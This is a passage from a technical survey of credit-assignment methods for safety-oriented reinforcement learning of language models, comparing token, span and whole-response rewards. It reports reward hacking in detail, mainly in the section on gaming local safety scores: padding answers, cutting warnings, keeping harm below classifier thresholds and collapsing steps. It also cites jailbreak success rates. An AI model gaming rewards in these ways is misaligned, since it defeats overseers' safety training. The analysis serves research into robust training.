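The experiment provides little evidence about long answers. A 48-token text has room for perhaps two or three sentences, so there are only a few places to put the reward. Even with a decay of 0.95, the first token receives 9% of a reward given at the end, but in a 1,000-token answer it would receive almost none. Sentence rewards could therefore have a larger advantage in long answers. But the judge would also have to score dozens of growing prefixes, and Wu and colleagues describe the extra classifier calls as a major limitation of their approach. Toxic language also tends to show in the words themselves, so a short toxicity test doesn't show whether the method would catch a dangerous combination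 of two medicines named 500 tokens apart, or a missing warning.

### When token scores change the goal

An alternative is to give −1 to every token that a classifier flags, but the total can rank responses very differently from a safety verdict. Suppose the classifier flags 30 tokens of propaganda that the leaflet answer quotes before condemning it, and 12 tokens of a working harmful instruction in another response. The leaflet answer gets −30 and the other response −12, so the harmful response scores higher even if every flag is reasonable for the words it covers.

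False alarms produce a similar shift. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, a careful 2,000-token answer loses 20 points on average and a 50-token refusal loses half a point. Training will favour the refusal, even though both responses are harmless. A trainer could restore the original goal by cancelling the accumulated penalties at the end marker and adding the verdict on the whole response. That would be potential-based shaping again, with the running total of penalties as the potential.

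*TLCR* provides some evidence that the effect is real. To label tokens, it gives GPT-4 a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and has it rewrite the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Words that GPT-4 deletes or replaces get a negative label, words it inserts get a positive one, and unchanged words are neutral. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the text before it. The token's reward is $2D - 1$, which is near zero when the classifier is uncertain.

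When the experimenters kept only the positive rewards, the model wrote longer responses because these collected more reward, while keeping only the negative rewards led to shorter responses. Both versions drifted far from the starting model. With a difference reward, extra length would earn nothing unless it changed the finished text's score. Wu and colleagues had a related problem in a question-answering task, where they scored individual sentences and clauses for relevance and factual accuracy. Dropping the relevance reward made the answers 76% longer on average because the model copied large amounts of text from its sources.

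Token rewards did well when they included both positive and negative values. The experimenters trained Llama-2-7B on conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Reward in PPO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| One score per response | 4.68 |
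| Fixed token rewards (−1, 0 or +1) | 4.89 |
| Continuous token rewards | 5.04 |

GPT-4's rewrites alone don't explain the gain. PPO with a whole-response reward scored only 4.21 when its reward model was trained on pairs of rejected responses and GPT-4's rewrites. The token rewards also seem to have trained the model toward a somewhat different goal, possibly a better one. The model with fixed token rewards scored 3.04 on the whole-response reward, well below the 4.28 scored by the model trained on that reward, but it did better on MT-Bench.

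None of this measures safety, although harmlessness was half of the training goal. Edit labels may also work less well for safety than for style. For example, GPT-4 could correct the dangerous advice "take this with that" by inserting "never" at the front. "Never" would get a positive label, but no word of the original advice would get a negative one, because GPT-4 deleted nothing.

#### A penalty that grows with each harmful token

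Changing the goal can be deliberate, since a running penalty gives the model a reason to stop partway through a harmful response. The causal GRPO method of Zhou and colleagues, published in March 2026, uses such a penalty. A small network reads the policy's internal activations and turns them into a vector meant to represent the intent behind the request. At each token $t$ of the response, the harm score is

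$$h_t = \max\big(0,\ \cos(z_t, z_0) - \tau\big)$$

where $z_0$ is the vector for the original harmful prompt, $z_t$ is the vector at that token, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Zhou and colleagues got the best results with $\tau = 0.2$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The safety reward is minus the sum of all the $h_t$. If the cosine stays at 0.7 while the response is harmful, each token costs 0.5, so breaking off after 10 tokens costs 5 points and carrying on for 100 costs 50.

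An empty response receives no penalty under this rule, so Zhou and colleagues add a general reward model that favours coherent, complete text. GRPO then converts the combined reward into one advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token. Although the method assesses safety at every token, the growing penalty therefore changes which responses score higher but doesn't focus the update on the harmful tokens within them.

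On three models newer than Llama-2, the success rate of attacks that force a harmful opening fell to zero, from 51.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 25.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and 11.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. This test resembles the training, which also started responses from forced openings. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request by encrypting it, still succeeded about a quarter of the time on all four models, down from between 75% and 96%. Scores in mathematics, coding and truthfulness rose or fell by less than four points, but the published tests don't measure over-refusal.

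Removing the harm penalty and keeping only the general reward left the models much more vulnerable, so the penalty clearly matters. It's unclear whether accumulating it over the response also matters, because Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the summed penalty with a single end-of-response penalty from the same network.

### Spans against tokens

Wang and colleagues found that span scores beat token scores when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, even though token scores are more local. In their method, GPT-4o writes a short critique of a summary and quotes up to two good phrases and two poor ones. A reward model learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotations. During PPO, every token in a good phrase gets +1, every token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get zero.

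They compared several ways of assigning the reward. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a summary follows one written by a person.

| Reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.195 |
| A label for each token | 0.196 |
| Quoted phrases, with most weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Quoted phrases, with most weight on the first words | 0.253 |
| One score per summary | 0.262 |
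| Quoted phrases without a critique | 0.275 |
| Quoted phrases based on human feedback | 0.286 |
| Quoted phrases with a critique | 0.291 |

On this measure, training with a label for each token achieved almost nothing. This result doesn't isolate the effect of token-level rewards, because the token labels differed from the quoted phrases in quality as well as density. The token labels covered about 70% of the tokens and fell mostly on verbs and function words, while the quoted phrases covered about 30%. Training with good token labels might have worked much better.

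The two weighting schemes are more informative because they start from quoted phrases and change only how the reward is divided within them. Both did worse than uniform weights, and also worse than a single score for the whole summary. The emphasis on nouns and verbs resembles the part-of-speech rule that Li, Sheng and colleagues used to label harmful words. Labels from that rule trained a good detector of harmful responses, but a similar idea made a poor reward in summarisation. Perhaps blame is best assigned to whole phrases here, because the words in a phrase are right or wrong together.

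Local rewards helped only when the spans were well chosen. In code generation, the average share of problems solved at the first attempt was 66.1% with spans produced from critiques, 62.5% with one score per program and 59.2% with spans produced without critiques. However, the labels didn't have to be very accurate. On the summaries, GPT-4o rated only 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor as actually poor, and the reward model found only 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o rated poor.

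Wang and colleagues argue that marking a token wrongly does more damage than missing it, since a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy the wrong way, while a missed token gets zero. I expect this to hold less well for safety, because if the reward model gives several phrases in the medicine answer positive rewards and misses the dangerous one, the answer as a whole earns a positive reward.

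Wu and colleagues found a similar result in question answering. Human judges preferred answers from the model trained on local rewards in 30.5% of cases and answers from the model trained on a single preference score in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. But the two sets of rewards came from different annotations, and the preference model picked the better of two responses only 57.2% of the time. A single score that weak is easy to beat, so the result reflects the labels as much as where the reward was placed.

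### When every answer in the group is unsafe

Local scores can also restore a training signal when a GRPO group contains no safe response. Take four unsafe responses with 10, 40, 60 and 90 harmful tokens, and let each harmful token cost 0.5, as in the example for causal GRPO. If the general reward is the same for all four, the group has a mean of −25 and a standard deviation of 14.6:

| Harmful tokens | Safety reward | Advantage |
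|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | +1.37 |
| 40 | −20 | +0.34 |
| 60 | −30 | −0.34 |
| 90 | −45 | −1.37 |

Comparing responses within the group now pushes the policy towards less harmful text. If the policy sometimes stops a harmful response a little earlier than usual, repeated updates can gradually shorten the harmful part, even if the policy never refuses at the start.

The drawback is the same as with graded scores for whole responses. GRPO reinforces the least harmful answers in each group, which here include even the one with 40 harmful tokens. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase.

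Assigning the penalties token by token avoids much of this. Suppose the best response gives 10 tokens of harmful instructions and then refuses. With reward-to-go and no group average subtracted, its harmful tokens get advantages between −5 and −0.5, and the refusal gets zero. Training then discourages the harmful text but does not directly encourage the switch to refusing.

An accurate value function supplies the missing credit. If the policy would usually go on to lose another 35 points, the token that starts the refusal raises the expected reward from −35 to 0 and gets a $\delta$ of +35. Each earlier harmful token gets a reward of −0.5, but the value function had already predicted that loss, so the token's $\delta$ is about zero. Some of the +35 still reaches the harmful tokens through the decay, but over many samples, responses that continue the harm from the same point cancel it.

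The number of harmful tokens is also a crude measure of harm. Ten tokens that supply the one detail an attacker lacks can do more damage than 90 tokens of vague encouragement, yet in this group the response with ten harmful tokens gets the largest reward. A trainer can weight each token by severity, but then the direction of the update depends on how well a classifier can rank harmful responses against each other, which is harder than telling them apart from safe ones.

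## Spreading one verdict over the tokens without span labels

A trainer who has only a verdict on the whole response can still avoid blaming every token equally. Several methods estimate which tokens the verdict depends on, so nobody has to mark the harmful text. Only two of them, one that tracks the judge's score as the text grows and one that masks words, come with safety tests on language models. The evidence for the rest comes from other tasks, such as robotics, general chat, mathematics and database queries.

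### Crediting each change in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take an ordinary reward model and read its score after every token. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the score of the answer up to token $t$, that token's reward is

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

This is the difference reward that Wu and colleagues used for toxic sentences, applied to single tokens, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. In the medicine answer, if the score stays at 2 until the second medicine is named and then falls to −1, the name gets a reward of −3.

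RED's main advance is that it needs less compute. Wu and colleagues had to run a separate classifier on every prefix. A reward model built on a language model already computes an internal state at each token as it processes text from left to right, so RED can apply the scoring layer to all of these states in one pass.

To test RED on safety, Li, Li and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a separate model to score each and applied RED to both. Some runs maximised half of helpfulness minus harm, while others adjusted the weight on harm during training. Most runs used PPO, but two used RLOO, which has no value function and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

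| Model and training | Safe responses, without RED | With RED | Helpfulness, without RED | With RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, fixed weight | 50.3% | 54.9% | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO, adjusted weight | 67.2% | 67.3% | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA-7B, RLOO, fixed weight | 44.2% | 37.0% | 1.33 | 2.27 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, fixed weight | 58.2% | 65.3% | 14.87 | 14.24 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO, adjusted weight | 51.6% | 57.3% | 15.36 | 16.57 |

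RED raised the share of safe responses in all four PPO settings, though by less than 0.1 points in one. With RLOO, the share fell by seven points, which is a concern because RLOO resembles GRPO more than PPO does.

The RLOO result wasn't a reasonable exchange of safety for helpfulness either, because the quantity that training was supposed to maximise was lower with RED. That quantity, half of helpfulness minus harm, averaged 0.28 before any reinforcement learning, 0.24 with RLOO alone and 0.11 with RED. It also fell slightly with RED in the fixed-weight LLaMA3 runs, from 7.66 to 7.50, although safety improved. In theory RED doesn't change the goal, but in practice it seems to change which of two competing rewards the policy learns from faster. The published results give one figure per setting without any measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

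How a method divides the score affects the results. On a question-answering dataset with LLaMA-7B, an earlier method that splits the score according to the reward model's attention weights scored an average of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for RED. Yet RED beat a single final reward even after the experimenters added random noise to every token's reward and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Random noise is a mild test, though, because a reward model's mistakes about unfinished text may not average out.

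### Scores for unfinished answers

RED depends on scores for partial responses, which the reward model was never trained to produce. Standard training compares only complete responses, so the loss doesn't determine what the score at token 500 of a longer response should be.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested a standard reward model based on Qwen3-4B. Its scores identified the better of two complete responses 90.3% of the time, but its scores halfway through each response did so only 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The score also typically moved by almost 3 points from one token to the next. With RED, a harmless word could therefore get a reward or penalty of that size for no reason, and PPO's decay would keep rewards on later tokens from fully cancelling it.

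Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the usual loss. For a response whose last token is $K$, they are

$$\sum_{k<K} \big(R_k - \text{sg}[R_K]\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k<K} \big(R_k - \text{sg}[R_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

where $R_k$ is the score after token $k$. The first pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next one. The marker sg, for "stop gradient", tells the trainer to treat the bracketed score as fixed, so the earlier score moves and the later one doesn't. Without it, the second penalty would pull each score towards the midpoint of its neighbours and blur a sharp drop over several tokens.

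Because squared error is smallest at the average, the reward model learns to predict the average final score given the text so far, which is what PPO's value function estimates. For example, if three quarters of the training answers that share a beginning end with a score of 2 and the rest with −2, the prediction with the smallest squared error for that beginning is 1.

The extra penalties raised the halfway accuracy of the Qwen3-4B model to 78.1% and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 88.9%, and barely changed accuracy on complete responses. The smallest models gained much less; the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 52.3% to 57.6%. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered afterwards. The same model could serve as PPO's value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training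 step by 19% without making the trained model worse.

None of this directly tests whether the method can locate harm. Nikulkov reports strong gains in the safety category of RewardBench 2, but that benchmark compares complete responses. Accuracy halfway through a response could also come from general signs of quality, such as a careful tone, that appear early and are unrelated to the dangerous sentence. The average depends on who writes the rest of the response. If careful models wrote the training answers, naming the first medicine will barely lower the score, even if the policy usually goes on to name the second. Nikulkov also warns that score changes at single tokens may be too noisy to use as rewards and suggests adding them up over sentences or steps.

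### Learning local scores from whole-response labels

A reward model can also be built to score parts of a response. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each response where the next token is hard to predict. Their model scores every segment and is trained to give the response people preferred a higher average score. They tested the method on general chat, not safety.

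The preference labels constrain only the average of the segment scores. Scores of (0, 0, −3) and (−1, −1, −1) both average −1 and fit a label equally well, so the model has to learn how to divide the score among segments by comparing many responses, much as GRPO does. Averaging also makes a harmful segment count for less in a longer answer. A segment that scores −4 lowers the result by 1 in an answer of four segments and by 0.2 in an answer of twenty.

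*Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses safety labels, though for simulated robots and cars instead of language models. An evaluator labels a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) safe or unsafe. The method treats that label as a noisy label for every state in the trajectory and trains an ordinary classifier on the states.

This can work because harmless states also appear in safe trajectories. In the medicine example, if one answer in eight were unsafe, advice to rest would be labelled "unsafe" in about 12.5% of its appearances, and the dangerous combination in all of them. A classifier with a threshold of 50% would separate the two. But if 60% of the answers were unsafe, the same threshold would also flag the advice to rest. A harmless phrase that usually appears in unsafe answers would be flagged in either case. In text,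 a state is everything written so far and almost never recurs exactly, so the classifier also has to recognise when two different prefixes are alike in ways relevant to safety.

### Masking words and judging again

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) measures a token's share of the verdict by removing the token. In its conversations, a simulated user works gradually towards a request that may be harmful or benign. A guard model gives a reply 1 point if it is safe, and a language model gives it another point if it helps a benign user. A smaller term rewards similarity to the system's guess at the user's intent.

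Once the reply is complete, the method selects the $k$ tokens with the highest attention in the model's last layer. It masks each of them alone and together with each of the others, and scores every masked version. The token's marginal contribution is the average of

$$\mathcal{I}(a) - \mathcal{I}(a')$$

where $\mathcal{I}(a)$ is the score of the full reply and $\mathcal{I}(a')$ the score of a masked version. They mask pairs because words can depend on each other. In "Do not transfer to accounts that are not verified", masking one "not" makes the instruction dangerous and masking both makes it harmless again.

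Suppose the selected tokens in the medicine answer are the two medicine names and eight harmless words, and consider only the guard's point. The full answer scores 0 and any version missing either name scores 1, so each name gets −1. Masking thus penalizes both names equally, whereas RED with accurate prefix scores would put the whole penalty on the second. But each harmless word also gets −0.2, because two of its ten masked versions also hide a medicine name. The contributions add up to −3.6, although the verdict lowered the score by only 1 point.

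Repetition causes a bigger problem in long answers. If an answer gives the same dangerous advice three times, masking any two tokens still leaves the advice intact, so the guard classifies every masked version as unsafe and no token gets any blame.

Belaire and colleagues trained a critic, a small network on top of a frozen language model, to predict each token's marginal contribution plus those still to come. They compared it with critics trained on two simpler divisions of credit, one that gives every token the same amount and one that gives later tokens more. On CARES-18k, a set of medical conversations, the critic trained on marginal contributions did better than both at resisting harmful requests and at helping benign users. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

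With the complete system, GPT-5.4-mini resisted 75.5% of the harmful CARES conversations, up from 45.9%, while the share of benign users it helped fell only from 99.0% to 96.2%. But the system also has a separate stage that estimates the user's intent, and the token scores may account for little of the gain. The critic averages its token scores over each of five candidate replies and favours the replies with higher averages, so each reply ends up with a single score. The experiment did not train the language model, so it did not test whether the token scores would help as training rewards.

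### Changing the weights but not the sign

RED can give a positive reward to a token in a response that the judge labeled harmful. Two recent extensions of GRPO prevent this. They multiply the response's advantage by a positive weight for each token, and the weights average 1, so every token's advantage has the same sign as the response's and the total over the tokens is unchanged.

Direction-aware token credit assignment, or DATC, bases the weights on the reward model's gradients. For each token, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, estimate $d_t$, the rate at which the reward would rise if the policy made that token slightly more likely. The advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is then

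$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T \cdot \text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage, the softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the shares are. In an unsafe answer, $A$ is negative, so tokens that lower the reward get the largest penalties.

With the GRPO advantage of −2.65 from the medicine example and $\tau = 1$, three tokens with $d$ values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 get advantages of −5.95, −1.58 and −0.42. The third token still gets a small penalty, even though it improves the answer according to the reward model. The method therefore reduces the noise from broadcasting but doesn't remove it.

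The estimate depends on both the policy and the reward model. Like the gradient, $d_t$ is close to zero for a token that the policy was almost certain to write, such as the second half of a medicine's name. RED does not account for the policy's certainty, so it could place the whole penalty on such a token.

DATC needs only one backward pass through the reward model for each response, but the reward model must split text into the same tokens as the policy. Hu and colleagues report higher average scores than GRPO on all four of their measures of general preferences, with base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. A safety guard might be harder to use, because the slope of an ordinary classifier's probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the guard's probability is close to 0 or 1.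 Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead would probably avoid this.

#### When a sensitive token deserves less credit

Counterfactual sensitivity weighting needs no gradients from a judge. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) gave a model its own solution to a mathematics problem, first with a note calling it brilliant and correct, then with one calling it terrible and wrong. They measured how each note changed the probability of every token in the solution.

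He, Wu and Wang conclude that these changes measure a token's sensitivity to the note, not its causal contribution to the answer. If the changes revealed which tokens deserve credit, the two notes should push tokens in opposite directions, but between 91.4% and 95.8% of the tokens that changed noticeably under both notes moved the same way. The most sensitive tokens were words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and operators hardly moved.

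The method therefore gives sensitive tokens slightly less credit, with a raw weight that never falls below 0.8. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% with this method and 36.7% with GRPO, while Qwen3-4B scored 68.3% and 65.0%. The explanation is less certain than the result, because giving the same tokens slightly more credit also beat GRPO. Stronger reductions made training collapse.

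The best argument for keeping the verdict's sign comes from another of their tests. For the most sensitive tokens, they set the sign of the advantage by the direction of the change under a note containing the correct answer. This reversed the sign for at most about 5% of tokens, yet within about 30 updates the reward fell from 0.8 to zero and the model was repeating words like "the" and "but".

The experiments covered only mathematics, and the method might transfer badly to safety. In a harmful answer, the model may start to correct itself with "But" or "Wait", and a refusal often depends on its first few words. Reducing the credit for such tokens could weaken the updates that matter most.

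### Two rewards for the same answer

Safety training normally rewards helpfulness too, and the two rewards can cancel out when added. Suppose the medicine answer is the most helpful in its group but unsafe, with an advantage of +1.2 for helpfulness and −1.2 for safety. Broadcasting the sum gives every token an advantage of zero, so the dangerous passage gets no penalty.

MRTPO, short for multi-reward-to-token policy optimization, divides each reward separately before adding them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, write down the information behind each reward, such as a required format, an error message or a reference answer. The policy then reads its own response twice, once with all of this information in the prompt and once with the information for one reward left out. The more its prediction at a token differs between the two readings, the more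 relevant that token is to the reward. If $q_{k,t}$ is the relevance of token $t$ to reward $k$ and $\bar q_k$ the average over the response, the weight is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5, so half of each advantage stays evenly spread.

Now suppose the 40 dangerous tokens are ten times as relevant to the safety reward as the average token, and helpfulness depends equally on every token:

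| | Dangerous passage | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safety | −6.6 | −0.975 |
| Sum | −5.4 | +0.225 |

The total over the response is still zero, but training now discourages the passage and mildly reinforces the sound advice around it. The example omits a cap that MRTPO applies when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.

Zhai and colleagues mention helpfulness and harmlessness as an example of multiple rewards, but they tested database queries, instructions with many constraints, and calls to software tools. MRTPO did best where there were the most rewards. With five to thirteen constraints per prompt, it beat the same rewards spread evenly by 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, a test with constraints that the models had not seen in training. In tool use, it finished close to the evenly spread version but learned faster. After ten training steps,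 97% of its outputs had the right format, compared with 2% for the evenly spread version. In the database-query task, shuffling the weights among the tokens eliminated the gain, so the positions of the weights mattered.

They also checked directly where the relevance fell. When an instruction required a certain closing phrase and the response included it, that phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the relevance. When required content was missing, the relevance moved to where that content should have been. This could help when a response omits a safety warning, since there is no text to highlight.

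MRTPO and the sensitivity method use similar measurements in opposite ways, since MRTPO gives sensitive tokens more credit. Part of the difference is probably how specific the information is. An error message that names a missing table points to a particular word, while praise or blame for a whole solution doesn't. But He, Wu and Wang got the same pattern when they replaced the praise and blame with correct and incorrect reference solutions, so specific information may not always be enough.

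The tokens most affected by safety feedback may depend on how specific the feedback is. A bare "unsafe" label would probably change the policy's predictions most in the opening words, where the policy might now refuse. A note that two named medicines are dangerous together might change the predictions at the names. Such notes would normally come from another language model, and Zhai and colleagues leave rewards judged by a language model for future work.

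### What moved the judge

Even a perfect attribution method would find the words that the verdict depends on, which may not be the words that cause harm. If a guard marks down any answer that names a drug, RED and masking both put the penalty on the drug's name, even when the answer gives a correct dose and every necessary warning. Broadcasting has the same bias on average, but more precise attribution lets the policy learn the guard's mistakes faster.

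The safety results for RED also depend on the judge. Its safe-response figures come from a learned model of harm. Li, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the trained models with the model before reinforcement learning, and told it to count any harmful response as a loss. For LLaMA3 with an adjusted weight, RED raised the share of safe responses by almost six points, but GPT-4's margin of wins over losses fell from 11.5 to 10.5 points. With RLOO, the safe share fell by seven points while GPT-4's margin rose from 1.5 to 6 points. GPT-4 also considers helpfulness and makes its own mistakes, so neither judge is conclusive.

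In the Robust Critics experiments, the rate of resisted attacks on CARES-18k ranged from 58.4% to 65.3% depending on which guard supplied the training reward. Critics trained on different guards' verdicts presumably also learn to attribute harm to somewhat different words.

A developer can test whether an attribution matches causal contribution, at least on a sample. If a method attributes the harm to token 330, the developer can use the policy to generate many continuations from just before that token and many from just after it, and a pharmacist can rate both sets without knowing which is which. If the second set is no more harmful than the first, the token may have affected the judge's verdict, but it didn't make the answer more dangerous.

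## How a model can game local safety scores

Local gaming means getting better local scores without writing a safer response. A policy can exploit the way the trainer combines the harm scores of individual sentences, even if every score is right. It can also exploit the classifier by finding wordings that score low but do the same harm. Most observed cases come from training on mathematics, where researchers can check the reward against the correct answer.

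### One harmful sentence in ten

In a ten-sentence answer, a classifier that reads each sentence by itself might give one sentence a harm score of 0.9 and the other nine 0.05 each. The penalty can be the mean, sum or maximum of these scores. The table shows how each penalty changes when the policy edits the answer.

| Version of the answer | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 sentences | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
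| Twenty harmless sentences added | 0.078 | 2.35 | 0.9 |
| Five harmless sentences cut | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.9 |
| Harm spread over three sentences at 0.4 | 0.138 | 1.65 | 0.4 |
| Harmful sentence removed | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

All three rules reward the last edit, which is the only one that makes the answer safer. But the mean also rewards padding, the sum rewards cutting useful text, and the maximum rewards spreading the harm across the answer.

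The rule also affects which tokens get the penalty. Suppose the harmful sentence is the fifth. The trainer can't compute the mean until the answer ends, so that penalty goes on the last token. With the sum, each sentence's score goes on that sentence's own last token. With the maximum, the whole penalty goes at the end of the worst sentence. Without decay or a value function, the tokens get these advantages:

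| Rule | Sentences 1 to 4 | Sentence 5 | Sentences 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.135 | −0.135 | −0.135 |
| Sum | −1.35 to −1.20 | −1.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| Maximum | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The maximum gives no feedback on anything after the fifth sentence. If the eighth scored 0.8, its tokens would still get zero until training had lowered the fifth's score below 0.8. If the trainer instead gives every token in a response the same reward, the rule only determines how responses rank against each other.

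### Padding a harmful answer

If one sentence in an answer of $n$ sentences has a harm score of 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the mean is $0.05 + 0.85/n$. A policy can bring this mean arbitrarily close to 0.05 by adding more sentences that score 0.05.

Suppose a GRPO group contains four copies of the original answer and four of the padded one. The padded answers get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. The harmful sentence appears in all eight, so if the trainer doesn't divide by response length, the updates to its probability cancel and training only makes padding more likely.

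In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions without giving it the answers. A process reward model estimated the probability that each step of the reasoning was correct. When the reward was the mean of these estimates, it rose to its ceiling while the answers became less accurate. They also tried the minimum, a stricter rule that scores a response by its weakest step, as taking the maximum does with harm scores. With this reward, average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%.

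Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw similar padding in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a process reward model that checks every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ the number marked correct, and $y$ the verdict (1 or 0). The policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on. If four steps are wrong in each version, $k/n$ rises from 0.79 to 0.90. This reward also led to the lowest accuracy of the four that they tried.

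The verdict was worth more than the step term in this formula, so a solution judged correct always scored higher than one judged wrong. The model still wrote many more steps, probably because when all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, their scores differ only in the step term, and GRPO magnifies that small difference.

Difference rewards remove the incentive to pad, since a harmless sentence earns nothing. This assumes that the guard judges long texts as accurately as short ones, and another experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. In a method called Selective Advantage, a token keeps the solution's advantage only if its step's label matches the advantage's sign. Tokens in correct steps keep a positive advantage, tokens in wrong steps keep a negative one, and all others get zero. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer,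 and the padding began to affect the reward model's labels, so that it marked few steps in the long solutions as wrong.

Selective Advantage, presumably with the step penalty in place, still had the best average accuracy on three tests, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Local labels can therefore help once the trainer has closed the loophole, at least in mathematics.

### Cutting text to cut the penalty

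Summing the sentence scores lets small penalties on harmless sentences accumulate. A careful answer of 28 such sentences gets a total penalty of 1.40, which is more than the penalty for the ten-sentence answer that contains the harm.

The policy may cut warnings first. A sentence about a drug interaction has to name a danger, and if the classifier gives it a harm score of 0.3 for that, dropping it lowers the total as much as dropping six ordinary sentences that score 0.05 each. A blanket refusal or an empty answer would have the lowest total.

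A trainer could count only scores above a threshold such as 0.5. The penalty for the original answer would then be 0.9 however many harmless sentences surround the harm. But three sentences scoring 0.4 each would add no penalty, so a model could still game the score by keeping every sentence below the threshold. A difference reward works better here too, because removing a harmless sentence doesn't change the score of the finished text. Removing a warning should raise that score, if the guard detects that the warning is missing.

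If local scores reward good text, a model can raise their sum by writing more of whatever scores well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in models trained on mathematics problems with a process reward model that scored correct steps positively and wrong ones negatively. In one nine-step solution, the first three steps only planned the work. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gave these planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave the first wrong step −1.07. A policy trained this way learns to plan without ever getting to the solution.

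Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

#### One enormous step

Policies can also exploit the way a trainer divides text into steps. In another of Rahman and colleagues' rewards, each of a solution's $K$ steps got $+1/K$ if it was correct and $-1/K$ if it was wrong. The trainer subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ of the group, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and added up the results from each step to the end. This sum made up a fifth of the advantage, with the verdict supplying the rest. If every step is correct, the sum at the first step is

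$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1/K - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

If most solutions in the group have five correct steps, $\mu$ is about 0.2. A five-step solution then gets 0, a ten-step solution gets $-1/\sigma$, and a one-step solution gets $+0.8/\sigma$. The policy learned to put its entire solution between a single pair of step markers.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by $K$, but subtracting the average matters just as much. Without the subtraction, the sum would be $1/\sigma$ for any number of steps. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem without dividing by the step count. When they subtracted an average reward at every step, their policy wrote one step with a huge number of tokens. They fixed this by spreading this baseline over tokens instead of steps.

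If a safety trainer splits answers at full stops and scores each piece, the policy could learn to join everything with semicolons. Scoring fixed stretches of, say, 50 tokens would prevent the policy from changing where the splits fall, although some stretches would begin or end mid-thought.

### Judging an answer by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Let $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ be the step scores and $w$ the worst step. The return that a step gets is

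$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and all the steps before it share the worst score, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. The last row of the table of advantages above shows this pattern.

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

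$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

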